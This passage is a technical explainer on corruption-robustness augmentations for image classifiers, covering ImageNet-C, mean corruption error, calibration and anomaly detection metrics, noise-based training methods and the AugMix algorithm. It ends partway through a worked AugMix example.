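# Corruption-robustness augmentations and their effects on clean accuracy and calibration

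## What corruption robustness, calibration and anomaly detection measure

Corruption-robustness augmentations alter an image classifier's training images so that it makes fewer mistakes on images with noise, blur, fog or similar damage. The best-known examples are AugMix, DeepAugment and PixMix, which appeared between 2019 and 2021. Users also care about the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images, whether its confidence matches how often it is right, and whether it can flag images of things outside its classes. Each property has its own test images and metrics.

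An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes the pixels of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. The network's last layer produces one number per class. The softmax function exponentiates each number and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives positive shares that add up to one. The class with the largest share is the prediction, and that share is the network's confidence. For example, a network might return "lighthouse" with a confidence of 0.83.

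Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit a large set of labelled images. Data augmentation alters those images but keeps their labels, so that the network learns from more varied examples. Almost every training recipe includes two mild forms of it, random cropping and left-right flipping. Researchers use a network trained with only these two as the baseline for comparing stronger augmentations.

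Classifiers are usually tested on new images from the same source as the training images. Accuracy on this test is called clean accuracy, and clean error is 100% minus clean accuracy. In use, the images change because lenses ice over, cameras shake and software compresses files. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes images that are degraded but still belong to one of the classifier's classes, such as a photograph of a dog in fog, from images that belong to none of them. A good classifier should still answer "dog" in the fog, with less confidence if the fog makes errors more likely, and should have low confidence on an image that belongs to no class. Corruption robustness concerns the degraded images, anomaly detection concerns the images outside the known classes, and calibration concerns the confidence values themselves.

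### The test images

Most of the training data in this field comes from three photograph datasets, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in 10 and 100 classes respectively, each with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, some as similar as Norwich terrier and Norfolk terrier, and 50,000 validation images that researchers use for testing.

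Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by damaging those validation images with software. The set covers 15 types of corruption in four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

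Each corruption type has five severity levels, which makes 75 corrupted versions of the validation set and 3.75 million test images. Where possible, the software varies the corruption between images, so that no two have the same fog pattern. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same method to the smaller CIFAR images.

At severity five, the hardest level, *fog* can hide the object from a person too. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering the internal representations of vision models, excludes this level because the corruption often obscures the object. Some of the error at severity five may therefore be impossible for any network to avoid.

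*AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) summed up the results for ordinary networks as a rise in error from 22% on the usual ImageNet test images to 64% on ImageNet-C. The figures in Hendrycks and Dietterich's tables are similar for ResNet-50, the 50-layer network on which most later papers test their methods. Its clean error was 23.9%, and its average error over all 75 corruptions works out at about 61%. These figures are for networks of that period trained only on ImageNet.

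ImageNet-P, from the same paper, tests how stable a network's predictions are over short sequences of more than 30 frames, in which a picture changes very slightly from one frame to the next. Each sequence uses one of ten perturbations, such as shifting the picture sideways by a pixel, tilting it, brightening it or adding a little snow. The flip probability is the chance that the predicted class changes between neighbouring frames or, for noise, between the clean first frame and a later one. A smaller network, ResNet-18, changed its prediction on 15.6% of frame pairs when the picture grew or shrank slightly. Dividing each flip probability by that of an older network, AlexNet, and averaging over the ten perturbations gives the mean flip rate (mFR). The calculation doesn't use the true label, so a network that predicted the same class for every frame would get a perfect score.

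ImageNet-R tests robustness to a change of medium rather than to image corruption. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) collected 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, such as paintings, cartoons, embroidery, origami, sculptures, tattoos and toys. They searched mainly on Flickr with queries such as "lighthouse cartoon". Paid annotators removed incorrect results, and graduate students then checked the remaining images. ImageNet's own annotators were told to accept only photographs, so networks trained on ImageNet have few renditions in their training data. A ResNet-50 misclassified 7.9% of ordinary photographs of the 200 classes and 63.9% of the renditions. Because adding noise to a photograph can't produce these renditions, ImageNet-R is a useful check on whether gains on synthetic corruptions extend to other kinds of image change.

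### Keeping the test corruptions out of training

ImageNet-C tests how a network copes with corruptions it has not met before. Training and testing a network on fog would show only that it can learn fog, and earlier experiments had found that training on one type of blur did not carry over to other blurs. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore specify that researchers should not train on the 15 test corruptions, and should say so if they do. Researchers may train on ImageNet, any other data and other distortions. They can tune their methods on four additional corruptions outside the 15 (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation).

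In *AugMix*, Hendrycks and colleagues followed the rule against training on the test corruptions. They started with an existing list of image operations and removed contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout (which blanks a square of the picture), because these may overlap with ImageNet-C. They also used no noise or blur. A rival method pastes patches of Gaussian noise into training images, and they switched it to uniform noise because the test set includes Gaussian noise.

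That last change shows a weakness in requiring training augmentations to be disjoint from the test corruptions. Uniform and Gaussian noise are different distributions, but they look similar to people and quite possibly to a network. *PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) compares noise-based augmentations in a separate table because some of them nearly overlap with the test corruptions and may have an unfair advantage. Disjointness is thus partly a matter of degree, and an ImageNet-C score is more informative when a method's training operations look nothing like the test corruptions. For this reason, later researchers built ImageNet-C-bar, a set of corruptions deliberately dissimilar to those in ImageNet-C.

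The rule against training on ImageNet-C's corruptions mostly no longer holds for today's largest models. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) points out that image collections scraped from the web already contain blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures, so models trained on them have seen such corruptions, even if unintentionally. By Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of how much the image features of two collections differ, ImageNet-C is about 40 from the web collection LAION, while the paper's own set of artificial distortions is about 70 from it. Recent models also have similarly high scores on ImageNet-C but differ widely on the new distortions. A web-trained model's high ImageNet-C score may therefore reflect exposure to the corruptions as much as robustness. This concern applies far less to the founding augmentation papers, whose main experiments trained only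 on CIFAR or ImageNet.

### Corruption error and its average

Some corruptions are harder than others, and a plain average would let the hard ones dominate. Hendrycks and Dietterich corrected for this by dividing by the errors of AlexNet, a network from 2012 with a clean error of 43.5%. Write $E_{s,c}$ for the error of the network under test on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, and $A_{s,c}$ for AlexNet's error on the same images. The corruption error is

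$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} A_{s,c}}$$

and the mean corruption error, mCE, is the average of the 15 values of $\mathrm{CE}_c$, usually in percent. Lower is better.

Suppose a network has errors of 40, 50, 65, 80 and 90% on Gaussian noise at the five severities, which sum to 325. AlexNet's errors on this corruption average 88.6%, a sum of 443, so the network's corruption error is 325/443, or 73.4%. On brightness, the same network has errors of 25, 27, 30, 34 and 40%, which sum to 156. AlexNet's errors there average 56.5%, a sum of 282.5, so the corruption error is 55.2%. If these two corruptions were the whole benchmark, the mCE would be 64.3%.

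The network in this example misclassifies 48.1% of the corrupted images. Its mCE of 64.3% means that its error rate is, on average over corruption types, 64.3% of AlexNet's. The figure can exceed 100%, and SqueezeNet, a very small network, has an mCE of 104.4%. Dividing by AlexNet's error also changes the weight of each corruption. Reducing the error on brightness by one percentage point lowers the corruption error for brightness by about 1.8 points, while the same reduction on Gaussian noise lowers the corruption error for noise by only 1.1, because AlexNet's error is higher on noise.

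A network can have a low mCE because it loses little accuracy under corruption, or because its clean accuracy is so high that it still does well after losing a lot. Relative mCE, a second measure from the same paper, isolates the accuracy loss by subtracting the network's clean error from the numerator and AlexNet's clean error from the denominator before dividing. ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7%, much better than AlexNet's, but a relative mCE of 105.0%, slightly worse than AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that most of the apparent progress in corruption robustness up to then came from progress in accuracy. Effective robustness, a later attempt to deal with the same problem, is accuracy on shifted data beyond what clean accuracy predicts.

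Two traps await anyone who compares mCE figures across papers. On CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, researchers skip the division by AlexNet and simply average the error rates, yet papers often print the result under the same name. When Hendrycks and colleagues give the baseline in *PixMix* an mCE of 50.0% on CIFAR-100-C, the network really did misclassify half of the corrupted pictures. Their ImageNet figures in the same paper do use the division. (CIFAR-C also ships with 19 corruptions, as Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, list them, although the augmentation papers average over 15.)

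The other trap is the baseline. A ResNet-50 with no special augmentation has a clean error of 23.9% in all three of the papers that matter most here, but its mCE differs:

| Paper | Clean error of baseline ResNet-50 | mCE of baseline ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Dietterich | 23.9% | 76.7% |
| *AugMix*, Hendrycks and colleagues | 23.9% | 80.6% |
| *PixMix*, Hendrycks and colleagues | 23.9% | 78.2% |

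The two baselines differ by almost four points, with no new method involved. A method that reached 75% would seem a modest improvement over the first baseline but a considerable one over the second. Comparisons between papers are therefore doubtful, although those within a single paper are safe.

### Calibration

A forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain on ten days should see rain on about seven of them. Calibration applies the same standard to a classifier. In the example that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use, 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should include 80 correct ones. Perfect calibration means that this match holds at every level of confidence:

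$$P(\text{prediction is correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

No finite test set can check this exactly, since hardly any two predictions share the same confidence to the last decimal. Researchers instead sort the predictions by confidence, cut them into groups called bins, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin. With $n$ predictions in all and $|B_m|$ of them in bin $m$, the expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

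$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The RMS calibration error squares each gap, averages the squares with the same weights, and takes the root:

$$\mathrm{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

Take 200 predictions in two bins:

| Bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
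|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 100 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Upper | 100 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

Each bin has a weight of one half, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125, or 12.5%. The RMS error is the square root of 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.0025, which is 0.146, or 14.6%. On the same bins, the RMS error is never smaller than the ECE, and the difference grows when one bin is much worse than the rest. The network in the table is overconfident in both bins, but neither formula distinguishes overconfidence from underconfidence.

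The choice of bins affects ECE. Guo and colleagues used bins of equal confidence width, whereas in *AugMix* Hendrycks and colleagues put 100 predictions in each bin, which makes bins narrower where predictions are dense. ECE is still commonly used, and *VOLTA* (2026), a study of training losses meant to improve calibration, presents it alongside the diagrams that plot accuracy against confidence.

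Accuracy and calibration don't always improve together. Guo and colleagues found that LeNet, a small 5-layer network from the 1990s, had confidence close to its accuracy on CIFAR-100, while a 110-layer ResNet was more accurate but badly overconfident. Making networks deeper or wider could lower their error while raising their ECE. A classifier can also be well calibrated but inaccurate. For example, a CIFAR-10 classifier that ignores the image, assigns 10% to each of the ten classes and picks one at random is right one time in ten, and its confidence is always 0.10. Its calibration error is therefore zero in expectation, although its clean error is 90%. Ovadia and colleagues note more generally that always predicting the overall frequency of each class, whatever the input, is perfectly calibrated but uninformative.

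The Brier score is meant to catch such cases, because it combines calibration with informativeness. For each image, it subtracts 1 from the predicted probability of the true class, then averages the squares of that difference and of the other classes' probabilities. A lower score is better, and no forecast scores better in expectation than the true probabilities. The guessing classifier scores 0.090. If the 200 predictions in the table above also concern ten classes, all predictions in a bin share the same confidence, and the network spreads its leftover probability evenly over the other nine classes, the network scores about 0.052. The Brier score therefore correctly ranks the overconfident but useful network above the guessing classifier.

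In the appendix to *AugMix*, Hendrycks and colleagues use a second version of the Brier score, which adds the square of the RMS calibration error to a "refinement" term, the average of accuracy times one minus accuracy. This version considers only the top prediction and whether it was right. It gives the network in the table 0.186 and the guessing classifier 0.09, so the guesser now scores better, because being reliably wrong nine times in ten counts as quite predictable. A Brier score of this kind should therefore be reported with accuracy rather than as a replacement for it.

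A model that is well calibrated on clean images may still be poorly calibrated on corrupted ones. Ovadia and colleagues tested temperature scaling, which divides the softmax inputs by a constant fitted on held-out images. It kept ECE low on images like the training images, but ECE rose steeply as corruption grew. The augmentation papers therefore also report calibration on ImageNet-C or CIFAR-C. In *PixMix*, the baseline ResNet-50 has an RMS calibration error of 5.6% on clean ImageNet and 12.0% on ImageNet-C.

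### Anomaly detection

Anomaly detection, also called out-of-distribution detection, is the task of flagging pictures that belong to none of a classifier's classes. The classifier assigns one of its labels even to these pictures. For example, a CIFAR-10 network given a picture of a kitchen will return "ship", "frog" or one of the other eight labels.

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed a simple detector that treats low network confidence as a sign of an anomaly and needs no extra training. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described it as a general-purpose baseline that is not easy to beat.

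The best threshold between low and high confidence depends on how harmful false alarms are, so researchers prefer a measure that doesn't need a threshold, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC is the probability that the detector ranks a random anomaly as more anomalous than a random normal picture. Suppose three normal pictures get confidences of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.55, and two anomalies get 0.70 and 0.40. The anomaly has the lower confidence in five of the six possible pairs of an anomaly and a normal picture, all except 0.70 against 0.55, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. A detector that ranks at random scores 50%, and a perfect one scores 100%.

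Values can fall below 50%. *PixMix* reports 41.9% for a baseline scene-recognition network when the anomalies were computer-generated blobs, which means the network was usually more confident about the blobs than about real scenes.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. Halving every confidence in the example leaves the AUROC at 83% but changes the calibration. Hendrycks and Gimpel gave random noise to a network that classifies handwritten digits. Its average confidence was 91%, far too high for images that contain no digit, but the AUROC for telling noise from digits was still 90% because the network's confidence on real digits was even higher. A method can therefore improve calibration without improving anomaly detection, or the reverse, although both are measured from the same confidences.

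The result also depends on the choice of anomalies. The ImageNet figures in *PixMix* average over seven sets: two kinds of random noise, blobs, close-ups of textures, house numbers and two collections of scenes. The noise and blob sets, three of the seven, are artificial patterns that few users will ever submit. Hendrycks and Gimpel also acknowledge that AUROC is poorly suited to the common situation in which anomalies are rare. Some papers add the area under the precision-recall curve, which takes the frequency of anomalies into account.

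### Whether the measures rise together

Augmentation papers normally begin by reporting a gain in robustness on ImageNet-C. A method that produces this gain may or may not also improve clean accuracy, calibration and anomaly detection.

If a network makes errors in fog because it relies on superficial detail, training that weakens this reliance might improve it on every measure. But robustness and anomaly detection may also conflict, because a network needs to keep its predictions steady on corrupted images and become less confident on anomalous ones, and both kinds of image differ from the training images. A network that has learned to ignore odd textures may also ignore what makes an anomaly odd. *PixMix*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, reported that strong augmentation had often improved robustness and harmed anomaly detection, and asked whether a single method could improve on the baseline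 in every respect at once (a Pareto improvement). Even if some methods can, the relative mCE of ResNet-50 suggests that their gain in robustness may only reflect a better network overall.

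## Why training on noise can cost accuracy on clean images

The simplest way to reduce errors on damaged images is to train on damaged images. A common form, Gaussian noise training, adds to every pixel a separate random number drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The curve's standard deviation, σ, sets the strength of the noise, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Such training usually reduces errors on the types of damage it includes, but it may not help with other types, and accuracy on clean images often falls.

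In *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) measured how training on blurred images affects accuracy on both blurred and sharp ones. They briefly trained VGG-16, a network already trained on sharp ImageNet photographs, on blurred images. They counted an answer as correct if the true class was among the network's top five. When every training image had the same strong defocus blur, accuracy on that blur rose from 61.0% to 88.4%, but accuracy on sharp images fell from 90.9% to 16.1%. When they mixed sharp images with four strengths of defocus blur, accuracy on the strong blur reached 87.0%, and accuracy on sharp images was 90.6%.

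The mixture also raised accuracy on simulated camera shake, which was absent from training, from 69.0% to 80.8%. This suggests that the network did more than memorise the blur it was trained on. However, accuracy on straight horizontal motion blur fell from 83.3% to 80.7%.

The evidence for memorisation is stronger for noise. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained ResNet-50 networks on 16 broad ImageNet classes, using a different distortion for each network. Each network beat human observers on its own distortion. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, scored close to the chance level of 6.25% on uniform noise, which looks much the same to people. Networks trained on eight distortions at once still scored only 11 to 14% on a noise type left out of the eight, compared with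 more than 70% for a network trained on that noise.

The share of damaged images in training also matters. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026), blurring only 10 to 20% of the training images raised accuracy on the most strongly blurred images from about 20% to above 80%. Clean accuracy fell as the share of blurred images grew, especially with strong blur.

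### Low and high frequencies

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Lopes and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation of why noise training helps with some corruptions and hurts with others. The explanation uses the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves, each a pattern of light and dark stripes with a certain spacing and direction. Low frequencies are widely spaced stripes that make up the broad areas of light and shade, and high frequencies are closely spaced stripes that make up fine detail such as fur and grain.

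A row of eight pixels with brightness 0.3, 0.5, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.9 is the sum of a slow part (0.4 for four pixels, then 0.8 for four) and a fast part that alternates between −0.1 and +0.1. Blur roughly averages each pixel with its neighbour, which removes the fast part and leaves the slow part almost intact. Fog and reduced contrast mainly alter the slow part. Gaussian noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, but natural images have most of their content in the low ones, so noise obscures the fine detail first.

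To find out which frequencies disturb a network, Yin and colleagues made a sensitivity heat map. They took a single wave $U$, scaled so that its squared pixel values sum to one, and added it to a test image $X$:

$$\tilde{X} = X + r\,v\,U$$

Here $v$ is the strength of the wave (4 for CIFAR-10, 15.7 for ImageNet) and $r$ is randomly +1 or −1. They added this wave to many images, measured the network's error on them, and coloured one point of the map by that error. They then repeated this for the other waves. The lowest frequencies are at the centre of the map.

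The map of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network shows high error everywhere except near the centre. Gaussian noise training greatly lowered the error at high frequencies but raised it slightly at the lowest ones. The accuracy figures on CIFAR-10-C follow the same pattern:

| Test images | Baseline | Gaussian noise training | Low-pass filter, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 74.5% |
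| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 87.7% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 81.9% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 69.2% |
| Average over corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 83.0% |

The last column is the best evidence for the explanation. This network had a filter that removed high frequencies from every image before the first layer, and it was trained without noise. Its accuracy also rose on noise and blur and fell on fog, contrast and clean images.

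Average accuracy understates the losses from noise training. It rose by 5.6 points even though the error on fog nearly tripled, from 10% to 28%. When Yin and colleagues divided the error on each corruption by the baseline model's error instead of AlexNet's, the mean corruption error fell only from 100% to 98%.

Reliance on low frequencies also explains the loss of accuracy on clean images. Yin and colleagues trained ImageNet networks on images with the low frequencies removed. The remaining detail was almost invisible to people, but the networks still reached 50% accuracy. Fine detail evidently contains a lot of information about the class, and a network loses that information when it stops using fine detail.

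The frequency account works less well for fog. If frequency were all that mattered, training on low-frequency noise should improve accuracy on fog. Yin and colleagues trained on noise with the same average spectrum as fog, and accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%, even though the heat map improved at low frequencies. They suggest that a network can learn to do without fine detail more easily than without low frequencies, which hold most of a natural image's content, but they did not test this directly.

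### Patch Gaussian

Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, tried to keep the benefits of noise while leaving fine detail usable. For each training image, their method takes these steps:

1. Pick a random point in the image as the centre of a square patch.
2. Set the width of the patch. It is 25 pixels for the main CIFAR-10 network, whose images are 32 pixels wide, and a random width of up to 250 pixels for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, whose images are 224 pixels wide.
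3. Draw a noise strength σ at random between 0 and 1.
4. Add Gaussian noise of that strength inside the patch, cut off any values below 0 or above 1, and leave the rest of the image alone.

Part of the patch often falls outside the image, so on CIFAR-10 the patch covers only about 40% of the image on average. A patch much larger than the image would make the method equivalent to ordinary Gaussian noise training. Extremely strong noise would erase everything in the patch, much as Cutout does.

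Fine detail outside the noisy patch still helps identify the object, so the network learns to use it, while the noise inside the patch penalises predictions that depend on it too heavily. Lopes and colleagues found signs of this in their heat maps. In networks trained with noise on the whole image, the first layer barely responded to high frequencies. With Patch Gaussian it did respond, but high-frequency waves caused fewer errors in the final prediction than in the baseline. However, for these maps they trained the whole-image networks with stronger noise than in their main results, which exaggerates the contrast.

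| Network | Baseline | Noise on whole image | Patch Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | clean 96.2%, mCE 100% | clean 94.1%, mCE 88.7% | clean 96.6%, mCE 79.7% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | clean 76.4%, mCE 75.3% | clean 75.6%, mCE 73.9% | clean 76.0%, mCE 71.4% |
| ResNet-200, ImageNet | clean 78.6%, mCE 67.5% | clean 78.7%, mCE 65.8% | clean 78.7%, mCE 60.4% |

(The CIFAR-10 mCE is relative to the baseline and the ImageNet mCE is relative to AlexNet.)

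On CIFAR-10, Patch Gaussian also improved robustness to corruptions other than noise. Its mCE excluding the noise corruptions was 85.8%, compared with 99.5% for adding noise to the whole image. With ResNet-50, Patch Gaussian slightly improved performance on fog, while whole-image noise slightly reduced it.

The claim in the paper's title, better robustness without lower clean accuracy, holds on CIFAR-10 and for the larger ImageNet network, but ResNet-50 lost 0.4 points of clean accuracy. That figure depends on how Lopes and colleagues chose their settings. They took the most noise-robust setting that met a minimum clean accuracy, measured on the clean test images. For ResNet-50 they set the minimum at 76.0%, which was below the baseline and exactly what the chosen network scored. A higher minimum might have given a smaller clean loss and less robustness.

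### Noise chosen to cause errors

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, showed that even plain Gaussian noise works much better with careful tuning. They continued training a finished ResNet-50 with σ fixed at 0.5, leaving half of each batch of images clean. Accuracy rose from 39.2% to 49.4% on ImageNet-C, and from 42.3% to 47.1% on the 12 corruptions that are not noise. Rusak and colleagues point out that Geirhos and colleagues, who saw no transfer to other corruptions, had used far stronger noise.

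Training this network on Gaussian noise broke the rule against training on any of the 15 test corruptions. Rusak and colleagues therefore also trained a network on speckle noise, which is stronger in brighter pixels and is one of the four corruptions set aside for tuning. That network reached 46.4%.

Their main method, adversarial noise training (ANT), replaces the bell curve with whatever distribution of noise causes the most errors. A small second network, the generator, turns random numbers into noise. The two networks train in alternation towards opposite goals:

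$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[L\bigl(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\bigr)\bigr],\qquad \delta\sim p_\phi,\quad \lVert\delta\rVert=\varepsilon$$

Training adjusts the weights θ of the classifier $f_\theta$ to lower the loss $L$ on noisy images $x+\delta$ with labels $y$, and adjusts the generator's weights φ to raise it. The total size of the noise, ε, stays fixed, because otherwise the generator could raise the loss just by making the noise stronger. The generator processes each pixel separately, so it can change the distribution of noise values but cannot create spatial patterns. Half of each batch is clean, 30% has noise from the current generator and 20% has noise from earlier versions. Without the noise from earlier versions, accuracy on ImageNet-C dropped by about two points.

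ANT reached 51.1% accuracy on ImageNet-C but 47.7% on the non-noise corruptions, only 0.6 points more than tuned Gaussian noise. The generator therefore mainly improved resistance to noise. Accuracy on fog fell from 46% to 44% with either method, while accuracy on contrast changes stayed at 39% with Gaussian noise and rose to 43% with ANT. A variant whose noise could form patterns of up to 3 × 3 pixels did better on snow, which these patterns resemble. Combining this variant with stylised images (photographs repainted in the style of artworks) raised accuracy on fog to 55% but reduced clean accuracy from 76.1% to 74.1%.

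Ordinary adversarial training, which computes a separate worst-case change for each image, has far worse side effects. Rusak and colleagues found that a ResNet-152 trained this way had 4.6% accuracy on fog, compared with 49.1% for the normally trained version.

### Later uses of the frequency analysis

Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio (2024), in *Fourier-basis functions to bridge augmentation gap*, turned the waves of the heat map into training material. Their method, Auxiliary Fourier-basis Augmentation (AFA), adds one random wave to each colour channel $c$ of an image:

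$$x^{a}_c=\mathrm{clamp}\bigl(x_c+\sigma_c A_{f_c,\omega_c}\bigr),\qquad A_{f,\omega}(u,v)=R\sin\bigl(2\pi f(u\cos\omega+v\sin\omega-\pi/4)\bigr)$$

The frequency $f$ and direction ω are uniformly random, $R$ scales the wave to unit size, and the strength σ comes from an exponential distribution, so strong waves are rare. The clamp keeps pixel values between 0 and 1.

Batch normalisation layers rescale a network's internal values by their average and spread, and the unusual statistics of striped images can disrupt this. AFA therefore trains on ordinary and striped images together, keeps separate normalisation statistics for the striped ones, and averages the two losses. At test time, the network uses only the ordinary statistics. Training a ResNet-50 this way raised its accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 46.2% and also improved its clean accuracy.

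On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 78.3% without AFA, 77.9% with it, and 72.3% when all training images had waves and there was no second branch. That last version also drops the ordinary images, which halves the computation, so the comparison does not show whether the separate statistics or the ordinary images protected clean accuracy.

AFA's results on ImageNet-C-bar, a set of corruptions designed to differ from those in ImageNet-C, call for some caution. Wang and colleagues list single-frequency noise and concentric sine waves among the set's corruptions, and both are close to the waves AFA uses in training. With AFA, ResNet-18 gained 6.9 points on ImageNet-C-bar but only 3.0 on ImageNet-C.

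*FastDINOv2* (2025) applies patched noise to DINOv2, a method that learns image features without labels. It speeds up training by starting with low-resolution images. This biases the network towards high frequencies, which the noise patches counteract. On a test with 100 ImageNet classes, the two changes together raised average accuracy under corruption from 46.8% to 52.9%, while clean accuracy fell from 78.6% to 78.4%. Accuracy rose by 25.4 points on Gaussian noise but by only 0.8 on fog. Adding noise to the whole image had lowered clean accuracy, as in the older studies.

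Other work suggests that the best frequencies to rely on differ between tasks. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on its dataset and architecture as well as its training method. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that networks for texture-dependent tasks relied on low-frequency cues that fog disrupts, and accuracy dropped by as much as 70%. Removing low frequencies recovered up to 40%. Noise training pushes networks towards low frequencies, so it is probably unsuitable for these tasks.

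### Which costs come from the kind of noise

The loss of clean accuracy depends heavily on how the noise enters training. All the networks below are ResNet-50s on ImageNet:

| Study and noise | Clean material left in training | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, Gaussian, σ up to 0.4 | none | 76.2% → 74.3% |
| Lopes and colleagues, Patch Gaussian, σ up to 1 | the area outside the patch | 76.4% → 76.0% |
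| Rusak and colleagues, Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | half of the images | 76.1% → 75.9% |
| Rusak and colleagues, ANT | half of the images | 76.1% → 76.0% |
| Vaish and colleagues, AFA | ordinary images alongside the striped ones | 75.6% → 76.5% |

Rusak and colleagues used stronger noise than Yin and colleagues but lost a tenth as much clean accuracy. They also started from an already trained network, and AFA takes twice the computation of its baseline, so training on clean images as well may not be the only reason for the small losses. Still, training on noise clearly doesn't have to reduce clean accuracy by two points.

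Taking fine detail away from a network appears to lower its clean accuracy even when no noise is involved. The low-pass filter used by Yin and colleagues cut ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 76.2% to 70.8%. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) reports a much smaller drop. Training a CIFAR-10 network to favour low frequencies lowered its accuracy on clean images by 0.6 points and raised it on corrupted images by 0.3, differences small enough to be chance.

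Training on noise also does little for accuracy on fog, and often makes it worse, even in the versions that protect clean accuracy. More varied alterations avoid this problem. Yin and colleagues also tested AutoAugment, a mixture of image operations chosen automatically for clean accuracy, after removing its brightness and contrast operations. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy to 96.9% on clean images, 94.6% on fog and 95.3% on contrast changes. It was less accurate than noise training on shot noise, at 78.3% against 92.3%, and slightly worse than the baseline on pixelation. AugMix takes its image operations from AutoAugment's list.

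## How AugMix mixes chains of simple image operations

AugMix alters several copies of a training photograph with simple operations such as rotation, averages the copies, and blends the average with the original. It also adds a consistency loss, which penalizes the network for giving different predictions on different versions of the same photograph. AugMix almost never produces the same alteration twice, unlike noise training, which repeatedly exposes the network to one kind of damage.

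### From one photograph to a mixed image

AugMix uses nine of AutoAugment's operations. Five of them move pixels: rotation, plus shearing (slanting the picture) and shifting, each either horizontally or vertically. The other four change pixel values:

- autocontrast stretches the range of values until the darkest pixel is black and the brightest is white
- equalise spreads the values evenly over the whole range
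- posterise reduces the number of shades
- solarise inverts all pixels brighter than a threshold

*AugMix* (Hendrycks et al.) excludes operations that overlap with ImageNet-C, but autocontrast and equalise still alter contrast, so some overlap remains.

The algorithm treats each training image as follows:

1. Draw three operations at random, each with a random strength where it has one. Apply only the first, the first two, or all three in a row, with equal probability. The result is one chain.
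2. Make two more chains in the same way, each starting from the original photograph.
3. Draw three positive weights $w_1, w_2, w_3$ that sum to one, and average the three results with these weights. The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution with all its parameters set to 1, which makes every split equally likely.
4. Draw a number $m$ between 0 and 1 from a Beta distribution, also with parameters of 1, which makes every value equally likely. Blend the average with the original photograph $x$:

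$$x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\mathrm{chain}_i(x)$$

For example, an image might be a row of two dark pixels and two light ones, with an edge between them. The weights might be 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and $m$ might be 0.4. Shifting the row leaves a gap at one end, which is filled with black in this example.

| Step | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
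| Chain 1: shift right by one pixel | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Chain 2: solarise above 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Chain 3: autocontrast, then shift left by one pixel | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Weighted average of the chains | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
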